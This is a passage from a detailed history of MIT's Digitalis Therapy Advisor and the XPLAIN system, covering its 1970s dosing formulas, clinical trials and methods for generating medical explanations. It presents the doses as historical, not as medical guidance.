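# The MIT Digitalis Therapy Advisor and the XPLAIN explanation system

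## The first Digitalis Advisor: dosing a dangerous drug by computer, 1974 to 1978

The Digitalis Therapy Advisor was a program developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to help physicians choose and adjust doses of digitalis, a group of heart drugs from the foxglove plant. It was an early expert system, a program that uses human experts' knowledge to give advice in a narrow field. Howard Silverman wrote the first version as a master's thesis in 1974. William Swartout, another MIT student, later rewrote it so that it could describe its own steps in English, and then built XPLAIN, a system that could also give medical reasons for those steps.

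### A common drug with a narrow margin

Digitalis makes the heart beat more strongly and steadies some irregular rhythms. Doctors prescribed it mainly for congestive heart failure and for rhythm disorders such as atrial fibrillation. In congestive heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly, and fluid backs up into the lungs and legs. In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of beating, and the lower chambers (the ventricles) often beat fast and irregularly. In 1971 digitalis ranked fifth among the drugs American physicians prescribed most often through pharmacies.

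Digitalis is also a poison, and the poisonous dose is close to the useful one. Swartout (1981), in *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs*, put the ratio of the useful dose to the poisonous dose at about 1 to 2. For aspirin, the ratio is about 1 to 20.

This narrow margin matters more because poisoning is hard to recognise. Silverman (1974), in *A Digitalis Therapy Advisor*, listed the usual signs as nausea, vomiting, loss of appetite, disturbed vision, extra heartbeats and certain abnormal rhythms. A very sick patient may have several of these without being poisoned, and a failing heart can produce extra beats on its own. Some toxic rhythms also resemble those caused by too little digitalis, so a doctor may give more to a patient who needs to stop taking it.

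Patients also respond so differently to digitalis that a dose that helps one can poison another. Some have what the MIT group called a sensitivity, a condition such as low blood potassium that strengthens their reaction to the drug. Others have weak kidneys and clear the drug slowly. Ogilvie and Ruedy, in *An Educational Program in Digitalis Therapy* (1972), surveyed 2,334 medical patients and found that 21.4% of digitalis courses ended in intoxication. Silverman cited estimates that as many as 30% of the patients who became toxic died.

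Doctors still use digitalis. The review *Digoxin Revisited* reports on the 2025 DIGIT-HF trial, which tested a low dose of digitoxin, a digitalis drug, in patients with advanced heart failure. Of those who took it, 39.5% died or were hospitalized for worsening heart failure, compared with 44.1% of those on placebo. The doses given below date from 1974 and are not medical guidance.

### Dosing by formula

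The body loses digitalis slowly, and it loses more per day when it holds more. A doctor in the 1970s therefore usually began with one or more large "loading" doses to raise the total amount in the body (the body store) to a useful level, then gave a small daily maintenance dose to replace what the patient had lost. The kidneys remove most digoxin, the most common preparation, so a patient with poor kidney function needs a smaller daily dose. Much of this is arithmetic, and by 1970 people had begun to use computers for it.

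*A Computer Program for Digitalis Dosage Regimens* (Jelliffe, Buell and colleagues, 1970) described a program that aided physicians by telephone. It used the patient's weight, kidney function, route of administration and estimated present store of the drug to produce a dosing schedule. The paper reported that adverse reactions fell from 31% to 12% over two years. *Reduction of Digitalis Toxicity by Computer-Assisted Glycoside Dosage Regimens* (Jelliffe, Buell and Kalaba, 1972) gave similar figures, with a fall from 35% to 12% in one group of patients and to 4% in another.

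Those are large improvements, but it is hard to know how much the program contributed to them. Ogilvie and Ruedy ran an educational campaign for doctors, with dosage guidelines and no computer, and the share of toxic courses in their hospital survey fell from 21.4% to 12.3%. Just getting physicians to think about the dose seems to have helped a lot.

A randomised trial reported by Peck, Sheiner and colleagues (1973) in *Computer-Assisted Digoxin Therapy* was less encouraging. It divided 42 patients into two groups. Physicians set a target blood concentration of digoxin for every patient and, at each visit, predicted what the concentration would be. In one group, a program also used body size and kidney function to suggest a dose that would reach the target. Patients did equally well in both groups, and none developed toxicity. The program came slightly closer than the physicians did, but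 its errors were still unacceptably large. Dose, body size and kidney function left much of the variation between patients unexplained, so Peck and colleagues concluded that doctors should measure the blood concentration and adjust the dose accordingly.

Lewis Sheiner, one of the trial's authors, had published a method for doing this in 1972. His program set a starting dose, then used a blood measurement to revise its estimate of how quickly the patient absorbed and cleared the drug, and computed a new dose. The cycle repeated until the patient was stable.

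Silverman thought both programs were useful but incomplete. Jelliffe's was for patients with normal thyroid and liver function and normal blood salts, which excluded many of the people in whom digitalis is most dangerous. It also supplied only a first guess at the dose and left the doctor to follow up. Sheiner's program did follow up, but it aimed for a blood level, and a patient short of potassium can be poisoned by a level that is safe for someone else. The doctor wants to know how the drug is affecting the heart, and a blood level is only indirect evidence of that.

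He also complained that a doctor would find the statistics in Sheiner's program hard to follow and might distrust the result. This problem, which is separate from the accuracy of the dose, occupied the MIT project longest.

### Building a model of one patient

Silverman worked in a group of MIT computer scientists and physicians at the Tufts-New England Medical Center in Boston. G. Anthony Gorry, a professor at MIT, supervised him. Stephen Pauker, a cardiologist with computing experience, had joined the group in 1971. He and a second cardiologist helped Silverman describe how an expert gives the drug. Swartout was not involved in this version.

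Gorry (1974), in the March research proposal *Computer Laboratory for Clinical Decision-Making*, argued that mathematical models often outperform the best physicians on ordinary cases but fail on unusual patients, because programs cannot adjust a formula as physicians can. Digitalis was a deliberate choice for studying this problem, since there was a decent mathematical model of how the body handles the drug, but the model was plainly not enough.

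Silverman called his program ANNA. It followed a procedure he had worked out with the cardiologists, in which the physician makes an educated guess, gives some of the drug, looks at the patient and then revises the guess. In his thesis, Silverman demonstrates it on an invented man named Claude Monet, who weighs 165 pounds and has heart failure and atrial fibrillation, with a ventricular rate of 152 beats a minute.

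A session with ANNA began with questions, mostly multiple choice, each with a specific later use. One was whether the patient was having premature ventricular contractions (extra beats that start in the lower chambers). These are an early sign of digitalis poisoning, so the doctor would later need to know whether they had been there before treatment. Another was why the patient needed digitalis, because the reason determined what would count as success. When the user reported heart failure, further questions covered how bad each symptom was, down to the number of stairs the patient could climb before getting out of breath.

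ANNA also checked the user's answers. In the sample session the user types 32 for creatinine, a waste product that accumulates in the blood when the kidneys fail. ANNA rejects the number as impossible, and the user corrects it to 3.2. When the user asks to give the drug by mouth, the program recommends injection for a pulse above 140, but it accepts the doctor's choice when the user repeats it.

ANNA used the answers to build what Silverman called a patient-specific model. One part held numbers for the dosing formula, such as weight and kidney function. The other held expectations about how the patient would show benefit or harm. ANNA assembled these expectations from a standard prototype that applied to everyone and stored prototypes for conditions such as atrial fibrillation and heart failure, so follow-up differed somewhat from patient to patient. The heart failure prototype, for instance,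 contained a rule about breathlessness when lying flat. If the patient had this symptom at the start, ANNA was to ask about it again at the next session and count any improvement as a therapeutic gain.

### From body store to daily dose

ANNA started with an estimate of 0.625 mg of digoxin for the body store, then adjusted it for weight and sensitivities. Low potassium, an underactive thyroid and disease of the heart muscle each cut the estimate to two-thirds (Swartout's work on XPLAIN later corrected the thyroid rule). Severe lack of oxygen in the blood cut it to half, and a milder lack cut it by less.

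Silverman gives no derivation for these fractions, which are round numbers. They lean towards caution because, he explains, a doctor can fix an underdose by giving more, while an overdose endangers the patient for as long as the drug remains in the body. He worried much less about conditions that make a patient *less* sensitive, since the follow-up sessions would catch those.

The sample patient was short of oxygen, and the program printed a target of 0.448 mg for his body store. It very probably calculated this by taking two-thirds of 0.625 mg and scaling the result up from a standard weight of 154 pounds to his 165, since that gives 0.446 mg.

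The next step was to find how much of that store he would lose in a day. Because the loss is proportional to the amount present, the store shrinks exponentially. If n₀ is the amount at the start and n is the amount after t days, then

n = n₀ e^(−λt)

where λ is the excretion constant, a daily rate of loss. The half-life is the time in which half the drug disappears, and setting n to half of n₀ gives

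λ = ln 2 / half-life = 0.693 / half-life

In a patient with normal kidneys the half-life of digoxin is about 1.6 days, so λ is 0.433 per day. In a patient with no kidney function at all, the drug can leave only by other routes. Silverman's appendix gives a half-life of 4.1 days for this case, and λ falls to 0.169. The difference between the two constants, 0.264, is the contribution of healthy kidneys. For anyone in between, with kidney function R expressed as a fraction of normal,

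λ = 0.169 + 0.264 R

Doctors could obtain R from a direct test of how fast the kidneys clear creatinine, dividing the result by a normal value of 125. Without that test ANNA fell back on the amount of creatinine in the blood:

R = (0.9 × weight in pounds) / (154 × blood creatinine)

The sample patient's kidney function is (0.9 × 165) / (154 × 3.2), or about 0.30, which ANNA printed as 30%. His excretion constant is then 0.169 + 0.264 × 0.30, or about 0.248.

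This constant is a continuous rate, so the fraction he loses over a whole day is slightly smaller, 1 − e^(−0.248), or about 22%. A maintenance dose M that keeps the body store B at the same daily peak has to replace exactly that:

M = B (1 − e^(−λ)) = 0.448 × 0.22 ≈ 0.099 mg a day

ANNA printed 0.099 mg. A man with the same body store and healthy kidneys would have needed about 0.158 mg, so ignoring the kidneys would have meant overdosing this patient by more than half every day. (The thesis is not quite consistent here. Its opening chapter gives the longer half-life as 4.4 days, which would lead to a dose of 0.096 mg. The printed dose fits the appendix.)

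For a patient with a rhythm disorder, ANNA recommended a first dose of 0.25 mg instead of the full 0.448 mg at once, and prompted the doctor to report back before giving any more. Silverman wanted the feedback to start with the first dose, while there was still time to avoid giving too much.

### Nine states of a patient

At the next session, ANNA rated the drug's benefit and harm separately, each as none, some or full. Silverman had considered a scale from 0 to 100 for each but decided against it, because nobody could say what it means for a patient to be "43% toxic".

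For atrial fibrillation, ANNA measured benefit by the pulse and counted a ventricular rate under 100 as full effect. For heart failure, it added up the changes in graded signs, and the total determined the grade of benefit. A drop in ankle swelling from 3+ to 1+, for example, counted as two units of improvement. When a patient had both conditions, atrial fibrillation took priority.

The program assessed harm similarly, except that some findings were enough on their own to indicate full toxicity: more than 15 extra ventricular beats a minute, extra beats arriving in runs or starting from several places in the heart, and certain blocks in the heart's electrical conduction. Nausea, loss of appetite, visual disturbance or a pulse below 60 only added to a score.

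Three grades of benefit and three of harm made nine combinations, each with its own advice. In five of them, the main advice, labeled "back off" in the table, was to stop the drug until the toxic signs passed, correct any sensitivity, and then slowly build up again to just below the level that had caused the toxicity.

| | No toxicity | Some toxicity | Full toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full benefit** | Go to the maintenance dose; loading is complete | Back off | Back off |
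| **Some benefit** | Give slightly more | Back off | Back off; consider another treatment |
| **No benefit** | Check that the patient is taking and absorbing the drug; measure the blood level; give more with care | Back off; consider another treatment | Stop and correct any sensitivity; if there is none, abandon digitalis |

The bottom left cell shows why ANNA was more than a dose calculator. When a patient did not respond, a formula could only raise the dose, whereas ANNA first flagged that the drug might not be reaching the blood. In that case, a larger dose could become dangerous as soon as absorption returned to normal.

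Silverman admitted that three grades were coarse, but argued that a rough grade would do little harm because the program would reassess the patient at the next session. That seems right for a patient under close watch in hospital, but less reassuring for one whom nobody will examine again for a week.

The second half of the demonstration takes place four hours later. Someone has mistakenly given the patient 0.5 mg, twice the dose ANNA recommended. His pulse has dropped from 152 to 92, and ANNA prompts the user to confirm that the change is significant, since something other than digitalis might have caused it. He also has new extra beats. In atrial fibrillation, a harmless kind of beat can look much like a true extra beat, so ANNA prompts the user to specify which kind these are. The user answers that they are true extra beats and that they come in runs.

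The patient now has the full therapeutic effect of the drug but is also fully toxic. ANNA recommends correcting the lack of oxygen, which may have helped to bring on the reaction, and withholding digitalis until the signs pass. It also recommends measuring the digoxin in his blood. ANNA uses this level as one more piece of evidence about the patient, whereas Sheiner's program aimed for a target blood level. The overdose also gives ANNA an upper limit for this man, which later doses will approach from below.

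### The trial

When Silverman finished the thesis, he could not say how good the program's advice was. He considered its questioning about 80% complete and thought a system better than unaided physicians was still a long way off. For the time being, he expected the program to be most useful in teaching medical students.

*Capturing clinical expertise* (Gorry, Silverman and Pauker, 1978) reports the clinical test of the program on a series of patients on a cardiology service. Clinicians managed the patients while the program followed each case and produced its own recommendations for comparison. Every patient who developed toxicity had received more digitalis than the program would have recommended. Gorry and colleagues concluded that a program of this type could handle acutely ill patients, including those with sensitivities.

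This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. A program that always recommended no digitalis would also have advised less than every poisoned patient received. To judge whether ANNA could identify the patients in danger, we need to know how many of the patients who stayed well also received more than it recommended. If most of them did, the result shows little more than that ANNA recommended low doses.

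We also can't know from a trial of this kind what would have happened to the toxic patients on the lower dose. They might have escaped poisoning and done just as well, but some might have been undertreated and left with a racing pulse or fluid in their lungs. Only a trial in which doctors acted on the program's advice, with a comparison group, could have settled this, and Peck and colleagues had already shown that such a trial was possible. Following the patients did establish that the program could take in real, complicated cases and return plausible advice. Swartout (1977), who rewrote the program in a language called OWL, described the trial simply as limited in his thesis, *A Digitalis Therapy Advisor with Explanations*.

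### The missing explanations

In 1974 Gorry had proposed programs that would give good advice and explain their behaviour in terms a clinician would understand, partly because a doctor with a seriously ill patient needs to know the basis for a recommendation. The physicians who helped build a program also needed to inspect its reasoning, and students could learn from it.

Silverman agreed, and he designed ANNA with this in mind. He stored much of its knowledge as separate statements, such as the conditions under which slow treatment is acceptable, rather than in a fixed sequence of instructions. This made the program slower, but it let another program find the reasons for a choice. He also sketched the questions that a doctor might ask a later version: why ANNA had requested some item, how it had computed the maintenance dose, and what would happen if the answer to a question were no. He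 wrote that explanation was "an essential component" of a Digitalis Advisor but was "as yet unimplemented".

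## Making the program describe its own steps, 1977 to 1979

Swartout took up the part that Silverman had left undone. By 1977 he had rewritten the Advisor so that it could print an English account of its methods and of what it had done for a particular patient. The program produced most of that English by translating its own instructions, so Swartout had to write those instructions in terms a physician would recognise.

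### Code in a physician's vocabulary

A program runs the same way whether a quantity is called "X" or "factor of reduction", but a routine that turns code into English takes most of its wording from such names. Swartout therefore used OWL, an English-based language under development at MIT, in which names were phrases built up from words. For example, the procedure that checked whether a patient's potassium made digitalis more dangerous was called `(CHECK (SENSITIVITY (DUE (TO POTASSIUM))))`.

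In his 1977 thesis, Swartout made it a rule that each procedure should stand for something an expert does when solving the problem, and that its name should summarize its steps. The top-level procedure was for beginning therapy. One of its steps was to check sensitivities, which had separate steps for calcium, potassium, thyroid function and so on. A doctor could read the description of one level and stop there, or ask about any step to see the level below.

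The rule failed where the program worked in a way no doctor would, as in its points system for judging whether heart failure was improving. A plain translation of that arithmetic would have meant little to a doctor, so Swartout wrote a description by hand and attached pieces of it to particular steps. The program printed only the pieces whose steps it had carried out.

### From code to English

The explanation routines translated both the code and a record that OWL's interpreter, which carried out the instructions, built as it ran them. Each time the interpreter ran a procedure, it saved an "event", which recorded when the procedure started and stopped, which instruction had called it, and which smaller events took place within it. The routines explained a method in general by going through the code and describing every branch. To explain how the program had handled one patient, they went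 through the events, which covered only the branches it had taken.

An English generator broke each OWL expression into smaller pieces until it reached single words, and used the type of link between the pieces to put them in order. For events it changed the verbs to the past tense, so "I check" became "I checked". Swartout knew that some people would object to a computer calling itself "I", but he preferred this to the third person or the passive voice.

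The OWL Advisor could answer four kinds of question, each in a general form and a form about the current patient:

| | In general | For this patient |
|---|---|---|
| **Method** | How do you check sensitivity due to potassium? | How did you check it? |
| **Use of a variable** | How do you use the factor of alteration? | How did you use it? |
| **Setting of a variable** | How do you set the factor of alteration? | How did you set it? |
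| **Place in the program** | Why do you check sensitivity due to potassium? | Why did you check it? |

The program scaled its target for the body store by a number called the factor of alteration, to allow for the patient's weight and sensitivities. Users had to enter their questions as formal commands because the program could not read English. They could also type "why?" whenever the program requested information.

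Users could also change an earlier answer from the same session, to correct a mistake or to see how much the answer mattered. The program kept an ordered list of the values its variables had taken, with links from each variable to the steps that had used it. When an answer changed, the program reran the steps that depended on it. If any of those steps produced a new value, the program reran the steps that depended on that value, and continued until nothing changed. In one demonstration, the user raises the patient's potassium from 4 to 4.2. The program reports that it made the same decision as before, because the new level is still not low enough to justify reducing the dose.

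Rerunning only some steps could be slower than starting again if a program's steps depended heavily on one another, because of the extra bookkeeping, although the Advisor's steps were fairly independent. The more important benefit was a short explanation, since the program had to describe only the steps it had rerun.

### Stored text and MYCIN's rules

Most programs of the time that explained anything used stored text, also called canned text, which the programmer wrote in advance and the computer displayed at the right moment. In *XPLAIN*, the journal article on his later system, Swartout (1983) gives the example of a program for adults that prints a message saying the patient is too young for it to treat. This method is easy to use in a small program, and the English can be as good as the programmer's. But if someone changes the code and forgets to update the text, the explanation can become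 false. The programmer must also foresee every question. And because the computer has no representation of what the text means, it can't draw an analogy between two explanations or restate one in less detail.

The other main approach was that of MYCIN, a Stanford program that helped doctors choose drugs for meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Its medical knowledge consisted largely of if-then rules. One rule was that if an organism is round and does not retain the Gram stain (a dye used to classify bacteria), there is strong evidence that it is *Neisseria*. MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by the program's developers, describes how Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, after which the group realised that an English version would be useful to doctors.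 The developers also credit a 1973 essay by Gorry, an early statement of his case for explanation, as a great influence, but their first command did not yet meet his standard.

The later version could replay a whole chain of rules. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives a session in which MYCIN prompts the user to say whether the patient caught an infection in hospital. When the user types WHY, MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, lists what it has already established, and prints the rule it is trying to apply. A second WHY moves up to the next goal, identifying the organism. The user can also type HOW to find out where an established fact came from, and for one of these facts the reply is that the user supplied it.

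MYCIN could translate new rules without any new text, because programmers built every rule from a library of 60 basic components, each with a template for reading it. Like the OWL Advisor, it avoided the risk that explanations would no longer match the code. It was worse at giving overviews. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, note that users who wanted a summary of several rules had to add a number to the WHY command to set the level of detail, and that they seldom did. Swartout's nested procedures gave doctors a summary at each level without this adjustment, if he had divided the problem sensibly.

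A deeper weakness of MYCIN's rules was that they often left out the medical reason for a conclusion. Wallis and Shortliffe give the example of a rule for serious infections with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which recommends carbenicillin and a drug from the aminoglycoside family. The rule doesn't mention that the two drugs strengthen each other's effect. An expert already knows this, but a student reading the rule learns what to prescribe without learning why. William Clancey ran into this problem when he tried to use MYCIN for teaching. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, he argued that such rules are compressed forms of underlying models of disease, and that only those models can justify them.

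### What the calcium and thyroid explanations left out

The OWL Advisor had the same weakness. High blood calcium (hypercalcemia) makes digitalis more dangerous, and Swartout's article reproduces the program's description of how it checks for this. If the calcium level is above 10 or the patient is receiving intravenous calcium, the program sets the "factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to 0.75 and adds hypercalcemia to the "reasons of reduction". Otherwise, it removes hypercalcemia from the reasons and sets the factor to 1.00, which leaves the dose unchanged.

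This is readable, and a doctor could use it to check the threshold and the size of the reduction. The account of a thyroid check on a particular patient is harder to follow. The program begins by reporting that it asked about myxedema, a severe form of underactive thyroid, and that the user said it was present. It then lists four actions:

1. It added myxedema to the "present and correctable conditions".
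2. It removed myxedema from the "degradable conditions", which left low potassium, lack of oxygen, heart muscle disease and possible potassium loss from diuretics on that list.
3. It set the factor of reduction due to myxedema to 0.67.
4. It added myxedema to the reasons of reduction.

Only the third action changes the dose. The other three are record-keeping, and Swartout thought describing them was more likely to confuse a physician than to help. A doctor remembers a patient's thyroid problem without taking a separate step, but a computer needs an instruction to record it, and a routine that translates every instruction will describe that one too.

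The account also gives a poor overview. A doctor most wants to know that the program will lower the dose because of the patient's thyroid, but readers have to work this out from the number 0.67 and the word "reduction".

A better generator might have fixed both of these faults by skipping the record-keeping and putting the main point first, but it could not have fixed the third, which is that the explanation contains no medical reason. When a user types "why?" in response to the request for a calcium level, the program replies that its top goal is to begin therapy, that one step is to check sensitivities, and that it is now checking the one due to calcium. This correctly shows where the question arises in the program, but it doesn't explain why calcium matters to a doctor who doubts that it does.

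The program lowered the dose for patients with high calcium because calcium and digitalis both increase the heart's automaticity, the tendency of parts other than its natural pacemaker to set the beat. Together they can cause a dangerous rhythm. Swartout knew this when he wrote the procedure, but the program needed only the threshold and the factor to calculate a dose. The reason never went into the code, so translating the code could not recover it. He compared this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

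Swartout distinguished between describing what a program does and justifying it, which means showing that its actions are reasonable given the facts and principles of the field. The translated code provided only descriptions. A justification can reassure a doctor that the advice rests on sound medicine, or reveal that a rule does not fit an unusual patient. It would still leave some details unexplained. For example, the effect of calcium on the heart explains why the dose should be reduced, but not why it should be reduced by exactly a quarter.

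The OWL Advisor did give medical reasons in a few places, where Swartout had written them in by hand. In the 1977 sample session, the user is asked whether the ventricles of a patient with atrial fibrillation have begun to beat regularly, and types "why?" The program prints two sentences translated from its code, then a stored note explaining that a regular beat suggests the ventricles are no longer taking their impulses from the upper chambers, which may be a sign of digitalis poisoning. The calcium explanation lacked a medical reason of this kind. To provide such reasons throughout the program as stored text, Swartout would have had to write a note for every step and revise it whenever he changed the code.

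### The questions doctors asked

At the time of his thesis, Swartout had only shown the program to some doctors and medical students. They generally understood the explanations, though some terms occasionally confused them. In the spring of 1979 he ran a series of informal trials to find out what people would ask if the program's commands did not limit them. Medical students and fellows (doctors in specialist training) ran the Advisor and asked questions aloud as they thought of them. Swartout answered the questions himself, and he recorded and transcribed the conversations.

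Swartout found three main kinds of question in the transcripts, including questions about the program's methods and requests for justification. One participant wanted to know how the program calculated the target for the body store, which the participant said was "a little lower than I anticipated". Another, reading the recommendations, asked why the program wanted to reduce the dose temporarily. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

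The third kind came from confusion about the program's own questions. One participant was unsure how to answer when asked whether the patient's renal function was stable, because the kidneys were working abnormally but not getting better or worse. Swartout confirmed that this counted as stable.

He did not formally analyze the transcripts, so the trials don't show how often each kind of question arose. The participants were also there to ask questions, and busy doctors might have asked fewer or different ones. But the trials do show that medically trained users wanted justifications without anyone suggesting the idea to them.

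The OWL Advisor's routines could already handle questions about methods. Confusion over a word like "stable" was much harder to resolve, because a program would need to work out how the user's understanding of the word differed from the way the program used it. Swartout did not attempt this in XPLAIN either, and concentrated on the questions that called for a justification. He had used his own medical knowledge to answer the question about surgery, and the program would need that knowledge too.

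## XPLAIN: writing the program from medical knowledge, 1980 to 1983

In his doctoral thesis, submitted in December 1980, Swartout looked for a way to keep the medical reasons he had left out of the OWL Advisor's code. He proposed giving a computer enough medical knowledge to write the program itself, and having it record how it arrived at each instruction.

Researchers had worked for years on automatic programming, in which one program writes another, but according to Swartout, using it to produce explanations was new. His system, XPLAIN, wrote new versions of two large parts of the Advisor: one that lowers the dose for patients with sensitivities and one that checks whether digitalis has poisoned a patient.

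### Facts, methods and a tree of goals

XPLAIN had five parts. The Writer, an automatic programmer, wrote the advice program from a domain model, which held facts about digitalis, and a set of domain principles, which held methods of treatment. As it worked, it built a refinement structure, a tree showing how it had broken each goal into smaller ones. An English generator used this tree to answer doctors' questions. The Writer completed the advice program in advance, so doctors ran an ordinary program.

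Swartout compared the two stores of knowledge to the two halves of medical school. In the first two years students learn facts about the body, and in the last two they learn how to act on those facts by watching experienced doctors. The domain model was mostly a network of causes. One arrow ran from low blood potassium to increased automaticity, which high calcium also causes. Another ran from increased automaticity to ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver and stop pumping blood. The model marked fibrillation as dangerous, but only the domain principles covered how to prevent it.

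The tree began with the goal "administer digitalis". The Writer broke this goal into steps, such as anticipating toxicity, and then broke those into smaller steps. Swartout compared this to a trip from New York to San Francisco, which breaks down into getting to the airport, buying a ticket and flying. The Writer stopped when it reached operations built into the computer system, such as multiplying two numbers. These operations, at the bottom of the tree, were the finished program, and the branches above them recorded where each one had come from.

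### Finding the sensitivities

The goal of anticipating toxicity shows how this worked. The Writer first looked for a domain principle with a matching goal. If several matched, it took the most specific, so a programmer could add a method for a special case without touching the general one. Here it found a principle for anticipating toxicity from any drug. The principle had three parts, with blanks for the Writer to fill in:

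| Part | General form | Filled in for potassium |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Anticipate toxicity from a drug | Anticipate toxicity from digitalis |
| **Domain rationale** | A finding causes a dangerous change, and too much of the drug causes the same change | Low potassium can lead to ventricular fibrillation, and so can too much digitalis |
| **Prototype method** | If the finding is present, reduce the dose; otherwise maintain it | If potassium is low, reduce the digitalis dose; otherwise maintain it |

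The Writer searched the domain model for every set of facts that matched a pattern called the domain rationale. According to Swartout's thesis, each match also had to pass three tests. The finding could not be the raised digitalis level itself. Each finding counted only once, even if it led to several dangers. The finding and the drug together had to be at least as dangerous as the sum of their separate effects.

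The three findings that passed were low potassium, high calcium and cardiomyopathy (disease of the heart muscle). The rationale in effect defined a sensitivity, and the Writer found the conditions that met the definition without being given a list. To add another sensitivity, a programmer would add its causes and effects to the domain model and run the Writer again.

The Writer made a copy of the method for each finding and saved the chain of causes that justified it. Each copy created smaller goals, such as determining whether the patient's potassium was low. The Writer produced a comparison with a lower threshold for potassium and with an upper threshold for calcium. Cardiomyopathy has no single level to measure, so the Writer used a more general principle to produce a yes-or-no question for the user.

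The person running the Writer supplied the thresholds and the size of each reduction, unless they were already stored. XPLAIN could therefore give a medical reason for lowering the dose, but not for the amount. In its sample output, a calcium level above 11 counted as high and reduced the dose to 0.8 of its previous value. The OWL Advisor had used different figures, which it could not justify either.

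### Putting the steps together

The Writer now had three separate steps, none of which covered a patient with two sensitivities. Medical facts determine whether such a patient needs one dose reduction or two, so the Writer made combining the steps another goal and searched for a principle that would achieve it.

The Writer found a principle that placed the steps in sequence. Each step passed its adjusted dose to the next, so a patient with two sensitivities received two reductions. Before using this principle, the Writer checked two things in the domain model.

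Reducing the dose once for each finding depended on two assumptions. The first was that none of the findings caused another. If high calcium caused low potassium, for example, a patient with high calcium would have both, and the program would reduce the dose twice when the underlying problem called for only one reduction. The second was that the effects of the findings added up. If having two of them was no worse than having one, a second reduction would be unnecessary.

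The principle also restricted how the Writer could carry out each reduction. Subtracting a fixed amount each time could make the dose negative. For example, three reductions of 0.1 mg would take a dose of 0.25 mg to −0.05 mg, and the program would need an extra step to catch the error. The principle therefore required multiplying the dose by a positive number smaller than one, which always keeps a positive dose positive. Because of this restriction, the Writer chose how to join the steps before it worked out the details of the reductions.

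### The thyroid mistake

The requirement that effects be additive exposed a mistake in the earlier Advisors, both of which had treated an underactive thyroid as a sensitivity. While building the domain model, the MIT group realised that the effect of myxedema, the severe form of the condition, was not additive with the others.

Swartout reports that the group went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. Myxedema is not a sensitivity, because it does not make the heart react more strongly to a given amount of the drug. Swartout moved advanced age out of the list of sensitivities for the same reason.

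This changes which number a program should adjust. In Silverman's formula, M = B (1 − e^(−λ)), M is the daily dose, B is the target body store, and λ is the excretion constant. A sensitivity to digitalis lowers B, whereas slower excretion lowers λ. Both reduce the daily dose, but slower excretion leaves the target body store unchanged. The old programs had set that target too low for these patients.

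Swartout thought automatic programming had helped by forcing him to think harder about the methods he was encoding. The thyroid case supports this, though people, not the program, noticed the problem as they wrote down what caused what. If they had recorded myxedema as a cause of increased automaticity and marked its effect as additive, the Writer would have accepted the mistake and XPLAIN would have printed a medical reason for it.

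### Answering "why?"

When the finished program requested the patient's potassium level, the user could type "why?" The English generator then started from the instruction the program was running and built its answer in four stages:

1. It chose a level of detail by moving up through the procedures until it was clear of steps that would mean nothing to a doctor.
2. It stated the general aim by naming the procedure one level higher. In this case, the aim was to anticipate digitalis toxicity.
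3. It located the domain rationale that had produced the step and translated it into English, with the matching facts in place of the blanks. For potassium, this meant explaining that a low level increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and that more digitalis increases automaticity too.
4. It described the step itself, which was to reduce the dose if potassium was low.

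The OWL Advisor's answer to a similar question about calcium had only listed the program's goals. XPLAIN's answer also began with a goal, but then described the danger the doctor was trying to avoid and the action the program would take, so a doctor who disagreed could say which part was wrong.

In the sample session, the user enters a potassium level of 3.7 and types "why?" again when the program requests the calcium level. The program explains that high calcium "also causes increased automaticity" and that it will reduce the dose if it finds high calcium, "as with decreased serum potassium". This answer is shorter than the first and leaves out ventricular fibrillation, which the first covered.

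The generator kept a list of the causal links it had already described. When a new chain joined one on the list, the generator stopped there instead of repeating the rest. When two links led to the same effect, it added the word "also".

The new English routines were not much more sophisticated than those of the OWL Advisor. Swartout credited most of the improvement to the record the Writer left. The answers fit this view, because their most useful sentences come from the domain rationale, which the older program did not have.

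The same record helped with summaries. When a user asked how it checked sensitivities, the OWL Advisor had printed seven steps, six of which began "I check sensitivity due to". The user learned which conditions the program checked but not what they had in common. XPLAIN could describe the domain principle instead of the code. It printed the definition of a sensitivity and the action to take, then listed the three findings that met the definition. A doctor could then also consider whether another of the patient's conditions belonged on the list.

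### Hiding the housekeeping

The programmer could attach a label, which Swartout called a viewpoint, to any step in a domain principle. The programmer gave a "computer viewpoint" to steps needed only for the computer's record-keeping, and the generator left those steps out of explanations for physicians. The instruction to maintain the dose had this label, so the potassium answer included only what happens when the level is low.

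The Writer copied labels along with steps, so one label in a principle covered every instruction that came from that principle. In a program written by hand, someone would have had to label each instruction separately.

The labels also let XPLAIN produce explanations for programmers. One of the program's questions was whether the patient had paroxysmal atrial tachycardia with block, a fast rhythm in the upper chambers of the heart that only partly reaches the ventricles. A physician who typed "why?" learned that too much digitalis may cause this rhythm, and that the rhythm is a highly specific sign of poisoning. With the computer viewpoint switched on, the answer instead described how the program set a variable to 1 if the sign was present and 0 if not, which a programmer looking for a fault would want to know. Someone still had to specify which kind of reader the explanation was for.

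If the physician typed "why?" again, the generator moved up a level and described checking the highly specific signs as one step in assessing toxicity. This answer was no more informative than the OWL Advisor's. XPLAIN could justify a step only when the principle behind it had a domain rationale, which supplied the medical facts for the explanation, and the principle at this level had none.

### Two formulas

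For arithmetic, XPLAIN printed formulas, which Swartout considered shorter and less ambiguous than English. In one example the patient's calcium is 13, above the threshold of 11, and the user wants to know how the program reduced the dose. The reply gives a formula and the value of each term:

new dose = old dose × reduction constant = 0.25 mg × 0.8 = 0.20 mg

The other formula came from the part of the program that assessed toxicity after the patient had taken the drug. Swartout first planned to have the Writer build this part by following the causes in the domain model. The program would score the signs of increased automaticity and of slowed conduction separately, then combine the results. Where several effects had the same cause, the program would count only the worst, since any one of them might justify lowering the dose.

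He dropped this plan after describing it to Pauker, the cardiologist who had worked on the first Advisor. Pauker felt that it did not reflect how he judged a patient. He looked for three classes of sign, which differed in how specifically they pointed to digitalis poisoning. The earlier Advisor had used these classes, and XPLAIN now did the same:

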